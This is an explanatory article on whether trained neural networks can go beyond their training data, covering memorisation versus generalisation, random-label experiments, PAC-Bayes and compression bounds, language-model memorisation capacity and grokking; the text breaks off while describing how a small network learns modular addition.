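# Can trained neural networks produce behaviour that is not in their training data?

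## What counts as behaviour absent from the training data

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, which a computer tunes on examples until the function's outputs are roughly right. Language models such as those behind ChatGPT, most image generators and the strongest game-playing programs are neural networks. Because a network learns from examples rather than a programmer's instructions, people have long asked whether it can do anything the examples do not contain or can only rearrange them. The evidence now ranges from tiny networks whose data and inner workings researchers know completely to the AI systems that proved open mathematical problems in 2026.

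### How training works

A network takes in numbers that stand for, say, pixels or words, multiplies them by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through simple nonlinear functions. It repeats this over many layers. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the outputs in the examples. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

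This happens even in a network with only two weights. Let its output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the training data be a single example with inputs 1 and 1 and the correct output 2. Training reduces the squared error, (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is the loss. Both weights start at 0, so the loss is 4. Its slope is −4 for each weight, and a step of one tenth of the slope raises both weights to 0.4 and lowers the loss to 1.44. After enough steps, the weights settle at 1 and 1, and the loss is zero.

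But weights of 5 and −3 also fit the example perfectly, as does any other pair that adds up to 2. These pairs can give different outputs on inputs that the example does not cover. For inputs of 2 and 0, weights of 1 and 1 give 2, while weights of 5 and −3 give 10. Since all these pairs fit the training data equally well, the training method determined which one the network learned. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount and arrives at the smallest pair that fits. Any such pressure towards simpler solutions is called regularisation, and it is implicit when nobody added it on purpose. Engineers usually add explicit regularisation too. A common form is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, so that a weight stays large only if fitting the data keeps increasing it. A network's behaviour on inputs outside its training data therefore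 depends on regularisation as well as on the data.

To test how a network behaves on inputs outside its training data, researchers hold some data back from training and measure the loss on that data. A network that has only fitted its training examples one by one does well on them and badly on the held-out data, which is called memorisation. Correct behaviour on inputs outside the training data is called generalisation. Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so a harder test uses inputs that differ in kind, known as out-of-distribution inputs.

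Language models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Nobody needs to have written down the right answer, so whether a behaviour is absent from "the training data" can depend on which stage the term refers to.

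### Three senses of "new"

In one sense, networks clearly produce things that are not in their data, because almost any long output is a string that nobody has written before. If a writer has only ten reasonable choices for each next word, a twenty-word sentence can take 10²⁰ forms, while the largest pretraining collections hold roughly 10¹³ words. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), McCoy and colleagues tested small models and found that most runs of five or more words were new, as were nearly all runs longer than six. But in models trained on Wikipedia articles, only 2 to 3 per cent of word pairs were new, compared with 6 per cent in human text.

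Merrill and Elazar (2024) found the opposite when they compared models with people in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*. Runs of more than four tokens were less often new in text from the Pythia models than in human writing, and larger models produced less novel text than smaller ones. Whichever pattern holds for current models, a new string shows very little, because a program that picked words at random would produce more new strings than either models or people.

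The interesting claims are narrower, and arithmetic can illustrate all of them. Suppose a network's training data contain only solved sums, such as 46 + 38 = 84, and solved products, such as 7 × 5 = 35, but not 47 + 38. If the network answers 85 for 47 + 38, it has produced a *new instance*, a correct output for an input absent from the training data. If it gets (3 + 4) × 5 right, although its training examples contain sums and products only separately, it has produced a *new combination*, which puts known parts together in a way the data do not contain. If researchers look inside the network and find that it adds the units, works out whether to carry a one, and includes it when adding the tens, that would be a *new procedure*, an internal method that the training examples do not show or describe, since they give only questions and answers.

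The answer 85 is not enough to tell which method the network used. The network might carry digits, or it might have memorised 46 + 38 = 84 and learned to add one to the answer when an input goes up by one. So a claim about procedures is a claim about the network's internal computation. It can be true even of sums the network saw in training, if the network computes them instead of recalling them.

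Behaviour is absent only relative to a stated body of data. If the training data included a primary-school textbook that describes carrying in arithmetic, carrying would no longer count as a new procedure, even if the network's weights were identical. Behaviour can also be absent from the data but already known to people. The results of the 2026 proofs were new to everyone, but it takes further work to establish whether their methods were new too.

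### From Lovelace to the blurry JPEG

People doubted that machines could produce anything new before electronic computers existed. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". But she also pointed out that it could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided its users knew the series of operations. In the terms above, she thought the engine could produce new instances but not new procedures.

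In his paper on whether machines can think, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gives several replies, of very different quality, to the objection that machines cannot originate anything. He asks who can be certain that his own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. He also replies that machines often took him by surprise. He thought people who found this impossible were assuming that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it sees the fact. A critic, in *What got lost in translation*, finds it peculiar to turn a remark about originating into one about surprising. That seems right, because even a pocket calculator can surprise someone who has not done the sum.

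Turing gives a better reply later in the paper, where he proposes building a simple "child" machine and teaching it. He predicted that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which is a fair description of modern practice. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that programmers specify how a network should learn from data, not how it should deliver the result, so its abilities are "discovered, not designed". Lovelace's premise, that somebody must know the operations in advance, no longer holds. This doesn't show that the machine has found operations of its own, because it might have found a very good way of copying.

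*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed", guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning. The paper argues that language pairs form with meaning, but a model's training text supplies only form, and nothing in training involves sharing a thought with a listener. On this view, readers supply the meaning themselves, as they do with any fluent text.

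The claim is mainly about meaning, and stitching allows many new combinations. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, distinguishes two readings of it. On the first, the claim describes only the task, which is to continue text according to how words go together, and leaves open how the network does it. On the second, it describes the method, and the network is a look-up table, a list of stored inputs with their outputs. A pure look-up table cannot produce new instances, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12.

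A sceptic can still claim that the network is a looser kind of lookup table, one that retrieves by resemblance. Yetman's example is a translator that groups words by the pairs of letters they contain. "Kitty" is not in its table, so it matches the word to "kitten" and correctly returns *chaton*. Yetman answers that sorting inputs by their features already amounts to representing those features, so the sceptic has conceded the point. That may be right, but calculation still works on some new inputs where resemblance fails. The sums 998 + 1 and 999 + 1 look almost identical, but their answers have no digit in common, so matching one sum to the other would give the wrong answer.

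The writer Ted Chiang gave the doubt another form in the *New Yorker* in 2023, when he compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. JPEG is an image format that saves space by throwing away detail. On this view the model cannot quote its sources exactly because it has not kept the words, and the resulting paraphrase only looks like original thought. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow replied in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) that the model does a different kind of compression. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints an article x. One can split that program in two: a program p that describes a whole set of m suitable articles, and about log m further bits to pick out x from among them, with

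|p| + log m ≈ K(x).

JPEG compression is designed to reconstruct x, whereas Fortnow's ideal language model keeps p, discards the bits that identify x, and draws another article from the set at random. Its outputs would therefore be new articles by design. No algorithm can find the ideal p in every case, which is one reason Fortnow expects real models to make mistakes.

Compression is also compatible with real computation. Yetman notes that the best predictor of a sequence is also its best compressor, and he considers compression one way a network could form internal representations. A rule for adding is much shorter than a long list of sums and covers sums that are not on the list. But some compression does not extend to new cases in this way. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, arguing that a more compact record of what he already understood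 would not advance anyone's understanding of the heavens. Experiments are needed to determine which kind of compression a particular network has performed.

### Rogers's argument, and the word "emergent"

Anna Rogers, who works on language technology at the IT University of Copenhagen, argued in the 2023 talk *A sanity check on emergent properties* that nobody had shown that language models do anything beyond their training data, and that nobody had a method for showing it. Rogers and Luccioni (2023) developed the argument in *Position*. When people say a model "was not trained for" an ability, they may mean only that its developers did not know the relevant data were in the training set. ChatGPT can produce plausible (and often illegal) chess moves, but the web is full of chess games. In this sense of the phrase, training a model only reveals, at great expense, what is on the web.

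In the stronger sense, behaviour is absent from the training data if the model had no training data for the ability. Rogers and Luccioni argue that showing this requires showing that nothing in the data could have been the basis for the output. Companies keep the training data of commercial models secret, and even with open data, researchers lacked a way to relate an output to the amount and kind of evidence behind it. New test questions do not solve the problem, because they may closely resemble something in the data. In three popular question-answering benchmarks, about 30 per cent of test items had near-duplicates in the accompanying training set. In *Facts on LLMs*, Rogers (2025) still saw no method that could detect more than obvious memorisation.

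For models trained on much of the web, the objection that a behaviour might have some basis in the training data was hard to answer. It has less force against a small network whose entire training set is a list that anyone can check, so much of the clear evidence comes from such networks. The objection also sets too high a standard of proof if taken literally. In the arithmetic example, the solved sums are certainly a basis for carrying, though none of them shows it. A network can depend entirely on its examples and still learn a method that none of them contains.

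Writers on language models have made the dispute worse by using "emergent" in two senses. It can mean an ability that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones (whether such abilities appear suddenly, or only seem to because of how researchers score them, is a separate dispute). It can also mean, loosely, an ability that nobody trained for. An ability that appears only in larger models isn't necessarily new in this second sense. Rogers and Luccioni observe that if the training data resemble the test, we should expect a larger model to do better simply because it has more capacity to learn those data.

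Both uses draw on an older idea from the study of complex systems, that a whole can behave in ways that are hard to predict from its parts, as an ant colony does. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) argues that networks are emergent in this sense, since a trained network can recognise cats although no single neuron does. Rogers and Luccioni accept this but note that it is equally true of a simple network that sorts texts into positive and negative. The two sides disagree less than it appears, because Havlík is comparing the network's abilities with its neurons, while Rogers is comparing them with its training data.

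Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want the word to carry a stricter requirement. Their model is physics. Fluid dynamics predicts how water flows from a few bulk quantities, without following any molecule. A network would show emergence if it had formed compressed internal variables of a similar kind, used them to produce its behaviour, and thereby allowed an explanation that leaves out the individual weights. They list five signs and expect at least some of them:

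- a new internal organisation that appears as the system grows
- an abrupt transition to such an organisation
- compressed representations that the system itself uses
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities
- competence that carries over from one task to another.

Good test results alone cannot meet this requirement. The order in a crystal arises by itself from simple parts, whereas training adjusts every weight in a network individually, using text already full of human knowledge, so it may have put an ability in piece by piece. In 2025 Krakauer and colleagues judged the evidence for language models provocative and incomplete. Their requirement is best read as a test for new procedures. A network could get unseen sums right by using many special-case rules, in which case it would have generalised without compressing much.

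### Four kinds of evidence

The clearest evidence comes from testing a network on examples held out of its training data. This evidence is stronger when researchers choose which examples to hold out. For instance, removing every sum that contains the number 47 is a stricter test than removing sums at random, because random removal leaves sums in the data that are very similar to each missing one.

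Even when nobody can inspect the training data, we may still be able to work out the most it could contain. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers. A training text of 10¹³ words could cover at most one pair in eight million, even if every word were a solved sum. A model that reliably adds ten-digit numbers drawn at random therefore cannot be recalling whole answers, although it might be assembling them from memorised pieces.

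Researchers can trace outputs back to training documents when the data are open. Merrill and Elazar built a search tool that checks whether a sequence of tokens of any length occurs in a collection, and its search time does not grow with the collection's size. Other methods estimate which documents most influenced an output. An exact match is strong evidence of copying, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that the content is absent from the training data, since the data can contain a paraphrase or translation of it.

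The remaining kind of evidence comes from reading or altering a network's internals. Yetman explains why it is needed with the example of a driver who reaches a school from a place she has never started from before. Her arrival alone doesn't show whether she had a map, tried every road, or always turned right, which happens to work in her town. To tell such cases apart in a network, researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation, such as working out the carry.

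One tool is a probe, a small model trained to read specific information from the network's internal activity. Researchers record the activity while the network adds, then train the probe to tell from it which sums need a carry. Success on new sums shows that the activity contains this information, but not that the network uses it, and a probe that is too powerful may be doing the arithmetic itself. Probes can also learn to detect something other than what researchers intended. Yetman recounts an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes seemed to detect whether a statement was true, until the researchers tested them on negated versions of the same statements and accuracy fell sharply, for some probes to below chance.

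An intervention changes the internal activity to test whether it causes the behaviour. Suppose the network is adding 42 and 31, which requires no carrying, and researchers set the suspected carry signal to "on". If the answer changes from 73 to 83, the network was using that signal as a carry. If the answer stays at 73, the probe found a signal that the network does not rely on, at least for that sum.

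## Image classifiers that can memorise random labels, and what learning theory concludes

A network with enough weights can store its training examples one by one, but it does not necessarily do so. An early, clear demonstration came from image classifiers, which take in the pixels of a picture and return a category such as "frog" or "truck". In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several standard classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training pictures and 10,000 test pictures in ten categories. They then trained the same networks again after replacing every training label with a random one. One frog might now be labelled "truck" and the next "ship", so a network could get the labels right only by memorising them.

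The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly. A small version of Inception, a design from Google, got 100 per cent of the random training labels right but only 9.78 per cent of the test labels, and guessing would get 10 per cent. Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted the training settings to help it, and training took only modestly longer than usual. The networks could also fit the labels when the pictures were replaced with random noise.

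With the true labels, Inception again fitted every training picture, but it also classified most of the test pictures correctly. Zhang and colleagues repeated this with and without weight decay and random cropping, two common forms of explicit regularisation. Random cropping is a form of data augmentation that trains the network on slightly different cut-outs of each picture. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that each network classified correctly.

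| Network | Cropping and weight decay | Cropping only | Weight decay only | Neither | Neither, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 89.05 | 89.31 | 86.03 | 85.75 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (small) | 81.22 | 79.66 | 77.36 | 76.07 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | – | – | 53.35 | 52.39 | 10.48 |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | – | – | 50.39 | 50.51 | 10.61 |

Weight decay changed the results by less than two points, and sometimes for the worse. Cropping added three or four. Regularisation mattered more on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training pictures in a thousand categories. There a full-sized Inception got 77.84 per cent of test pictures right with all its regularisers on and 59.80 per cent with none. That is a big loss, but guessing would get 0.1 per cent, so most of the ability to generalise survived. The same network without regularisers could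 also fit 95 per cent of the random ImageNet labels. (Weight decay does more in some small networks trained on arithmetic, where it helps to bring about generalisation long after the network has fitted its data.)

The correct answers on test pictures are new instances, and a pure look-up table could not have given them. The plain networks had the same training pictures as Inception and fitted them about as perfectly, yet without regularisers the better one scored 33 points lower on the test. Inception's advantage therefore came from its design rather than the data. It is a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in the picture, so whatever it learns about an ear in one corner also works in the others.

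### Why the classical bounds became empty

Statistical learning theorists try to prove how well a model will do on new examples from its performance on the training examples. Let h be the function that a trained network computes, R(h) its error rate on new examples, and R̂(h) its error rate on the n training examples. Classical theorems bound the gap between R(h) and R̂(h) in terms of the richness of H, the class of all functions the network could compute with some setting of its weights.

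One measure of richness is Rademacher complexity. Take the n training inputs and toss a coin for each, giving it a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1. Then find the function in H that agrees best with the tosses, and average its agreement over all possible tosses:

ℛₙ(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ].

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples, every h in H then satisfies

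R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2ℛₙ(H) + 3√(log(2/δ) / 2n).

If the network can fit any labels, then for each set of tosses some h in H has h(xᵢ) = σᵢ for every input. Each product σᵢh(xᵢ) is then 1, and so is their average, so the complexity is 1. Even if the training error is zero, the theorem guarantees only that the error on new examples is at most 2, or 200 per cent. A sharper version for error rates drops the factor of 2 and guarantees at most 100 per cent. Theorists call such bounds vacuous because an error rate can never exceed 100 per cent.

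The other classical measure, the VC dimension, fares no better. It is the largest number d of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and it gives a bound of the form

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + O(√(d log n / n)),

where O( ) hides a constant factor. If the network can fit any labels on all n training inputs, then d is at least n, and the square root is at least √(log n). For 50,000 pictures that is about 3.3, when anything above 1 is useless. It does not take an enormous network to reach this point. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + k weights can fit any labels on n examples of k numbers each. The cropped CIFAR-10 pictures have 2,352 numbers each, so about 102,000 weights would be enough. The small Inception had 1.6 million.

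These theorems are still true, but H is the same whether the labels are real or random, so they give the same guarantee for a network that gets 86 per cent of new pictures right as for one that gets 10 per cent right. To explain the difference, we have to look at which function training found.

### Why training tends to find simple fits

The network with two weights illustrated how gradient descent can choose among perfect fits. Zhang and colleagues give the general argument for linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Each step of gradient descent adds some multiple of a training example to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they always remain a combination of the training examples, w = Xᵀα, where the rows of X are the examples. A perfect fit also requires Xw = y, where y lists the correct outputs. Together these give

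XXᵀα = y,

which has a single solution if none of the examples is a combination of the others. That solution has the smallest norm (the length of the list of weights, treated as an arrow) of all the perfect fits. In the two-weight example, XXᵀ is 2 and y is 2, so α is 1 and the weights are 1 and 1.

Fits of this kind can be very accurate on new data. Zhang and colleagues used the equation, with a standard measure of similarity in place of XXᵀ, to fit a collection of handwritten digits exactly and without regularisation. The resulting classifier got only 1.2 per cent of new digits wrong. But a small norm can't fully explain this accuracy, because when they processed the images with a set of filters before fitting, the norm rose from about 220 to 390 while the error fell by half.

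Researchers have proposed other sources of simplicity. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an overview of the subject, describes evidence that weights chosen at random are far more likely to produce a simple function than a complicated one. It also describes a bias in training itself. The network quickly learns a pattern common to many examples because all of them adjust the weights towards it, whereas only a single example adjusts the weights towards a label that fits no pattern.

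Researchers dispute how much of this is due to gradient descent. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks its role is overrated, and points to experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a set fit the data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. On this account, most weight settings that fit the data also generalise well, and a training method would miss them only if it strongly favoured the settings that generalise poorly.

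A preference for simplicity also accounts for double descent, in which a model's error on new examples falls, rises and then falls again as the model gets more weights. Textbooks taught the first fall and the rise, which happens because the model starts to fit accidents of the training data. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that the error can fall a second time if the model keeps growing after it has fitted the training data perfectly. Wilson reproduces this with a linear model whose inputs are many noisy copies of the right answer. When there are as many weights as examples, normally only one setting of the weights fits exactly, and it may need large positive and negative weights to cancel the noise in those examples. With many more weights than examples, countless settings fit, and the one with the smallest norm spreads its weight over all the copies, so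 most of the noise averages out.

Benign overfitting is the related finding that a model can fit noise in its training data and still do well on new examples. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted all the labels, including the wrong ones, but their test accuracy fell gradually as the share of random labels grew. The usual explanation is that the network learns the general pattern and makes small local exceptions for examples that don't fit it. Memorising can even help. If most birds in the data fly, it is better to store the penguin as an exception than to change the general rule for birds to fit it.

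Wilson's example of benign overfitting is a polynomial with powers of x up to x¹⁵⁰. Training minimises its error plus a penalty Σ γʲwⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1, so higher powers are penalised more heavily. The model fits a straight line to points that lie on one, but uses the high powers to fit pure noise exactly. This well-understood model therefore behaves much as Zhang's networks did. Wilson calls its preference a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model can represent almost anything but favours simple solutions when they fit the data.

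### Bounds that depend on the network found

Wilson also argues that the right mathematics has existed for decades. Consider a single function h, chosen before anyone looks at the data. Its training error is an average over n independent trials, like the share of heads in n coin tosses, and a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the chance that its true error is higher by more than t at no more than e^(−2nt²). Training picks h after seeing the data, however, so the guarantee has to cover every function that training might pick. To achieve this, we divide the total permitted chance of failure, δ, among all the functions in advance, giving each a share P(h), with the shares adding up to at most 1. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to P(h)δ and solving for t gives

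R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n ).

This bound depends on P(h), the share given to the function that training found, instead of on the size of the class. We can assign the shares however we like, as long as we do it without looking at the data. A compression bound gives larger shares to functions with shorter descriptions. If a function can be stored in C bits, its share is about 2⁻ᶜ, and log 1/P(h) is about 0.69C. PAC-Bayes bounds refine this by considering a spread of similar networks instead of one, which reduces the number of bits needed.

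This bound passes the test that the classical bounds failed. A random choice among ten categories carries 3.32 bits, so 50,000 random labels carry about 166,000 bits. Anyone who has the pictures and a network that fits those labels can recover the labels, so no description of the network can be much shorter than 166,000 bits. The square root is then at least √(0.69 × 166,000 / 100,000), or 1.07. Because this exceeds 1, the bound is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. A network trained on true labels may have a much shorter description. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) proved with 95 per cent confidence that a CIFAR-10 classifier with millions of weights would get at most 16.6 per cent of new pictures wrong. The researchers had to train the network in a specially compressible form to get a bound that low.

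*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) later gave the first bounds for language models that beat random guessing. The bounds applied to compressed versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The compressed model would predict the next token wrongly at most 96.4 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 99.99 per cent for random guessing, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. The bound for the uncompressed model was vacuous.

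A year later Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted every token as an example instead of every document, which made n vastly larger. One of their models was LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights, in a version that stores each weight in about 2 bits. The size of the penalty is easy to estimate:

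- The compressed model takes about 14 billion bits, so log 1/P(h) is about 0.69 × 14 billion, or 9.7 billion.
- Setting δ to 0.05, for 95 per cent confidence, adds only 3.
- The text contains 1.2 trillion tokens, so 2n is 2.4 trillion.
- The square root of 9.7 billion divided by 2.4 trillion is about 0.064.

The model's true error is therefore at most about 6.4 percentage points above its measured error. The published bound was 47.5 per cent, so the compressed model got roughly 40 per cent of the sampled tokens wrong. The compressed model writes good text, so the guarantee applies to a model people could use. The guarantee also covers more than knowledge of which words tend to follow which. When Lotfi and colleagues computed similar bounds for simple tables of word sequences, the best table's bound was 10.5 bits per token, compared with 7.6 for GPT-2.

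It is less clear whether such bounds explain why networks generalise. The same estimate gives the 70-billion-weight LLaMA2 a penalty of about 20 points, and its published bound was 58.3 per cent, although in practice it predicts text better than the smaller model. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived bounds that do improve with model size when the training data grow too. But *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) makes a more basic objection to the 2022 result for image networks. That result's measure of complexity hardly changed with the amount of training data, whereas a real explanation ought to reflect that more data make the task easier. The bound might instead be measuring how good the compression method is.

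Wilson replies to complaints of this kind that it is informative that large networks can be compressed so far at all. That seems right, but it leaves a gap in the argument. The theorem guarantees that a simple function which fits the data will generalise, but it does not explain why training so often finds one. Wilson accepts that we still don't know why larger networks have a stronger bias towards simplicity, so "Not so mysterious" is a fair title if it means that some mystery remains.

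### How much a language model can memorise

A network has plenty of room to memorise a small image collection. The small Inception stored 166,000 bits of random labels in 1.6 million weights, or about a tenth of a bit per weight. Language models have less room relative to their training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models can memorise by training small ones on strings of random tokens. Since the strings had no pattern, anything the models learned about them was memorisation.

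Each string had 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A trained model gives higher probabilities to tokens it has memorised, and a standard coding method can use those probabilities to shorten the description of the string. The number of bits saved measures how much the model has memorised. As Morris and colleagues added more strings, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.9 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 fully memorised strings. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorisation.

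The figure depends on what the model has to memorise. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 bits per weight for random labels in another family of small networks. All of these are minimum estimates of what the networks could hold, because training may not find the best way to store the data.

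Even at the highest figure, a model could hold only a small fraction of a modern training set. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of that text. It could still have memorised many passages, especially repeated ones, but it can't contain most of its training text word for word. This estimate assumes that a figure from models with at most 20 million weights also holds for a model hundreds of times larger.

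Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity. With more text, the models memorised less about each passage and got better at predicting new text. Double descent appeared at the point where capacity ran out. One explanation is that a full model has to share information between examples, which amounts to learning general patterns. This can't be why Zhang's image networks generalised, because they had more than enough capacity. Limited capacity may lead a network to learn general patterns, but networks often learn them even when they have capacity to spare.

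The same experiments cast doubt on a common test for memorisation, in which researchers give a model the start of a training passage and see whether it produces the rest. When the training set was large and contained no duplicates, the models could complete training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so those completions reflected good prediction rather than memorisation.

### What the theorems leave open

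All these bounds concern new examples from the same source as the training examples. For CIFAR-10, that means more small pictures collected in the same way, with the same ten categories. The bound for LLaMA2 is narrower, covering only new continuations of contexts already in the text, averaged over those contexts. Lotfi and colleagues point out that many continuations are possible at most points in a text, so predicting them well still requires generalisation. But the bound does not extend to new contexts, so it gives no guarantee for a new kind of prompt.

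The bounds also do not identify a network's procedure. A short description rules out a network that has merely stored thousands of unrelated labels. It does not distinguish a network that recognises ships by their shape from one that relies on blue water, if their descriptions are equally short and they make equally few mistakes. The two would behave very differently on pictures of ships in dry dock.

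Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, produced this kind of divergence in a small language model. They trained it on strings such as *ab* and *aaabbb*, which obey two rules: the numbers of *a*s and *b*s are equal, and no *a* comes after a *b*. They then gave it openings such as *abaa*, which already break the second rule and so never occur in the training data. The model completed 43.7 per cent of these with equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s, whereas an untrained network never did. They trained two more models, one with extra examples designed to encourage this behaviour and one with extra examples designed to discourage it. All three models had the same minimal loss on ordinary test strings but differed widely on the rule-breaking openings, so no bound on the test loss could have distinguished them.

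No theorem can guarantee success on unfamiliar inputs without further assumptions. Suppose that only four pictures are possible, and the training data label three of them "yes" or "no". Two labellings of all four pictures fit those labels, one with "yes" for the last picture and one with "no". Averaged over all 16 possible labellings, every learning method therefore gets the unseen picture right half the time. The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this by showing that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible labellings. With Zhang's random labels, the training labels likewise gave no information about the other labels, and the networks scored no better than chance on unseen pictures.

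Our world differs from the average possible world, though. Wilson argues that real data tend to have short descriptions and that neural networks tend to learn functions with short descriptions, which would explain why the same design can do well on pictures, text and tables of numbers. A network can succeed far from its training data if the kind of function it tends to learn also fits the data there. Experiments are needed to tell whether it does in a given case.

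Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested one such preference on dynamical systems, which are sets of equations that determine how a point moves, in this case through three dimensions. They used a random rotation to turn the point's position into ten numbers, added noise, and trained a network to predict the next ten numbers. The training data came from three systems, including the Lorenz system, which traces a butterfly shape. They kept three other systems out of the training data entirely.

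The network had 500 neurons with fixed random connections, followed by a bottleneck, a narrow trained layer that all the information had to pass through. Without the bottleneck, the network learned its training data but failed on new rotations of the same systems and on the held-out systems. With it, the network did about as well on the held-out systems as on new rotations of the familiar ones. Error was lowest with a bottleneck ten neurons wide, the same as the input, rather than with the narrowest one. Even at that width, the layer's activity varied mainly in three dimensions and closely matched the true position of the point, so reducing 500 neurons to ten was enough for training to find the right three dimensions.

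Rajpal and Goodman also compared how well this three-dimensional summary, V, predicts its own next state with how well the individual neurons, Y₁ to Y₅₀₀, predict it separately:

Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Yᵢ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁),

where I is the amount of information one quantity gives about another. During training Ψ fell and then rose, while the prediction error fell throughout. After training, networks with more predictive summaries tended to make smaller errors. This is close to what Krakauer and colleagues ask of emergence, that a network form compressed variables and use them. But it is a correlation, and Rajpal and Goodman leave open whether a network could generalise in this way without such a summary.

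The held-out systems were new but shared some features with the training systems. All six follow smooth paths in three dimensions, the rotations were of the same kind, and Rajpal and Goodman adjusted the sampling so that the systems would be about equally hard to predict. The bottleneck therefore imposed an assumption that was also true of the test systems. The network also predicts only one step ahead from the real signal, and cannot generate a path from its own predictions. It may have learned a general way to continue smooth curves rather than the laws that govern the points.

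## Modular addition: a small network that moves from memorising to computing

If a task is small enough, researchers can work out a network's procedure from its weights. Low error on test examples is not enough to identify it. The best-studied case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again after twelve. This is written 10 + 4 = 2 (mod 12). With a modulus of 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 3 + 6 makes 9, which wraps round to 2.

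With a modulus of 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. A typical experiment trains a network on 30 per cent of them, chosen at random, and tests it on the rest. The network receives each number as a separate symbol without digits, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) compares the task to a Sudoku, since the network has to fill the gaps in a table. A new sum shares symbols with sums in the training data, but the network can't use them to work out the answer until it has learned how the symbols relate to one another.

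### Accuracy that arrives late

Power and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on about a dozen tables of this kind. In their best-known run, the network trained on half the table for division with a modulus of 97 (a divided by b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b). It got almost all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. Until about step 100,000, its accuracy on the held-out examples stayed close to chance and its loss on them rose, so an engineer following normal practice would have stopped the run and concluded that the network had only memorised. Accuracy on the held-out examples became nearly perfect only near step one million. Power and colleagues named this delayed improvement "grokking".

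The wait is longer when there is less training data. For a table showing how rearrangements of five objects combine, the networks needed about a quarter of the entries to generalise at all. Near that point, cutting the training data by 1 per cent made the typical wait 40 to 50 per cent longer. With plenty of data, accuracy on training and held-out examples rose almost together. The networks failed to generalise on some tables. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they never generalised within the time allowed, even when trained on 95 per cent of the entries.

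### How the network adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of these networks had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30 per cent of the sums modulo 113, and it grokked after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The network had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle and addition as rotation.

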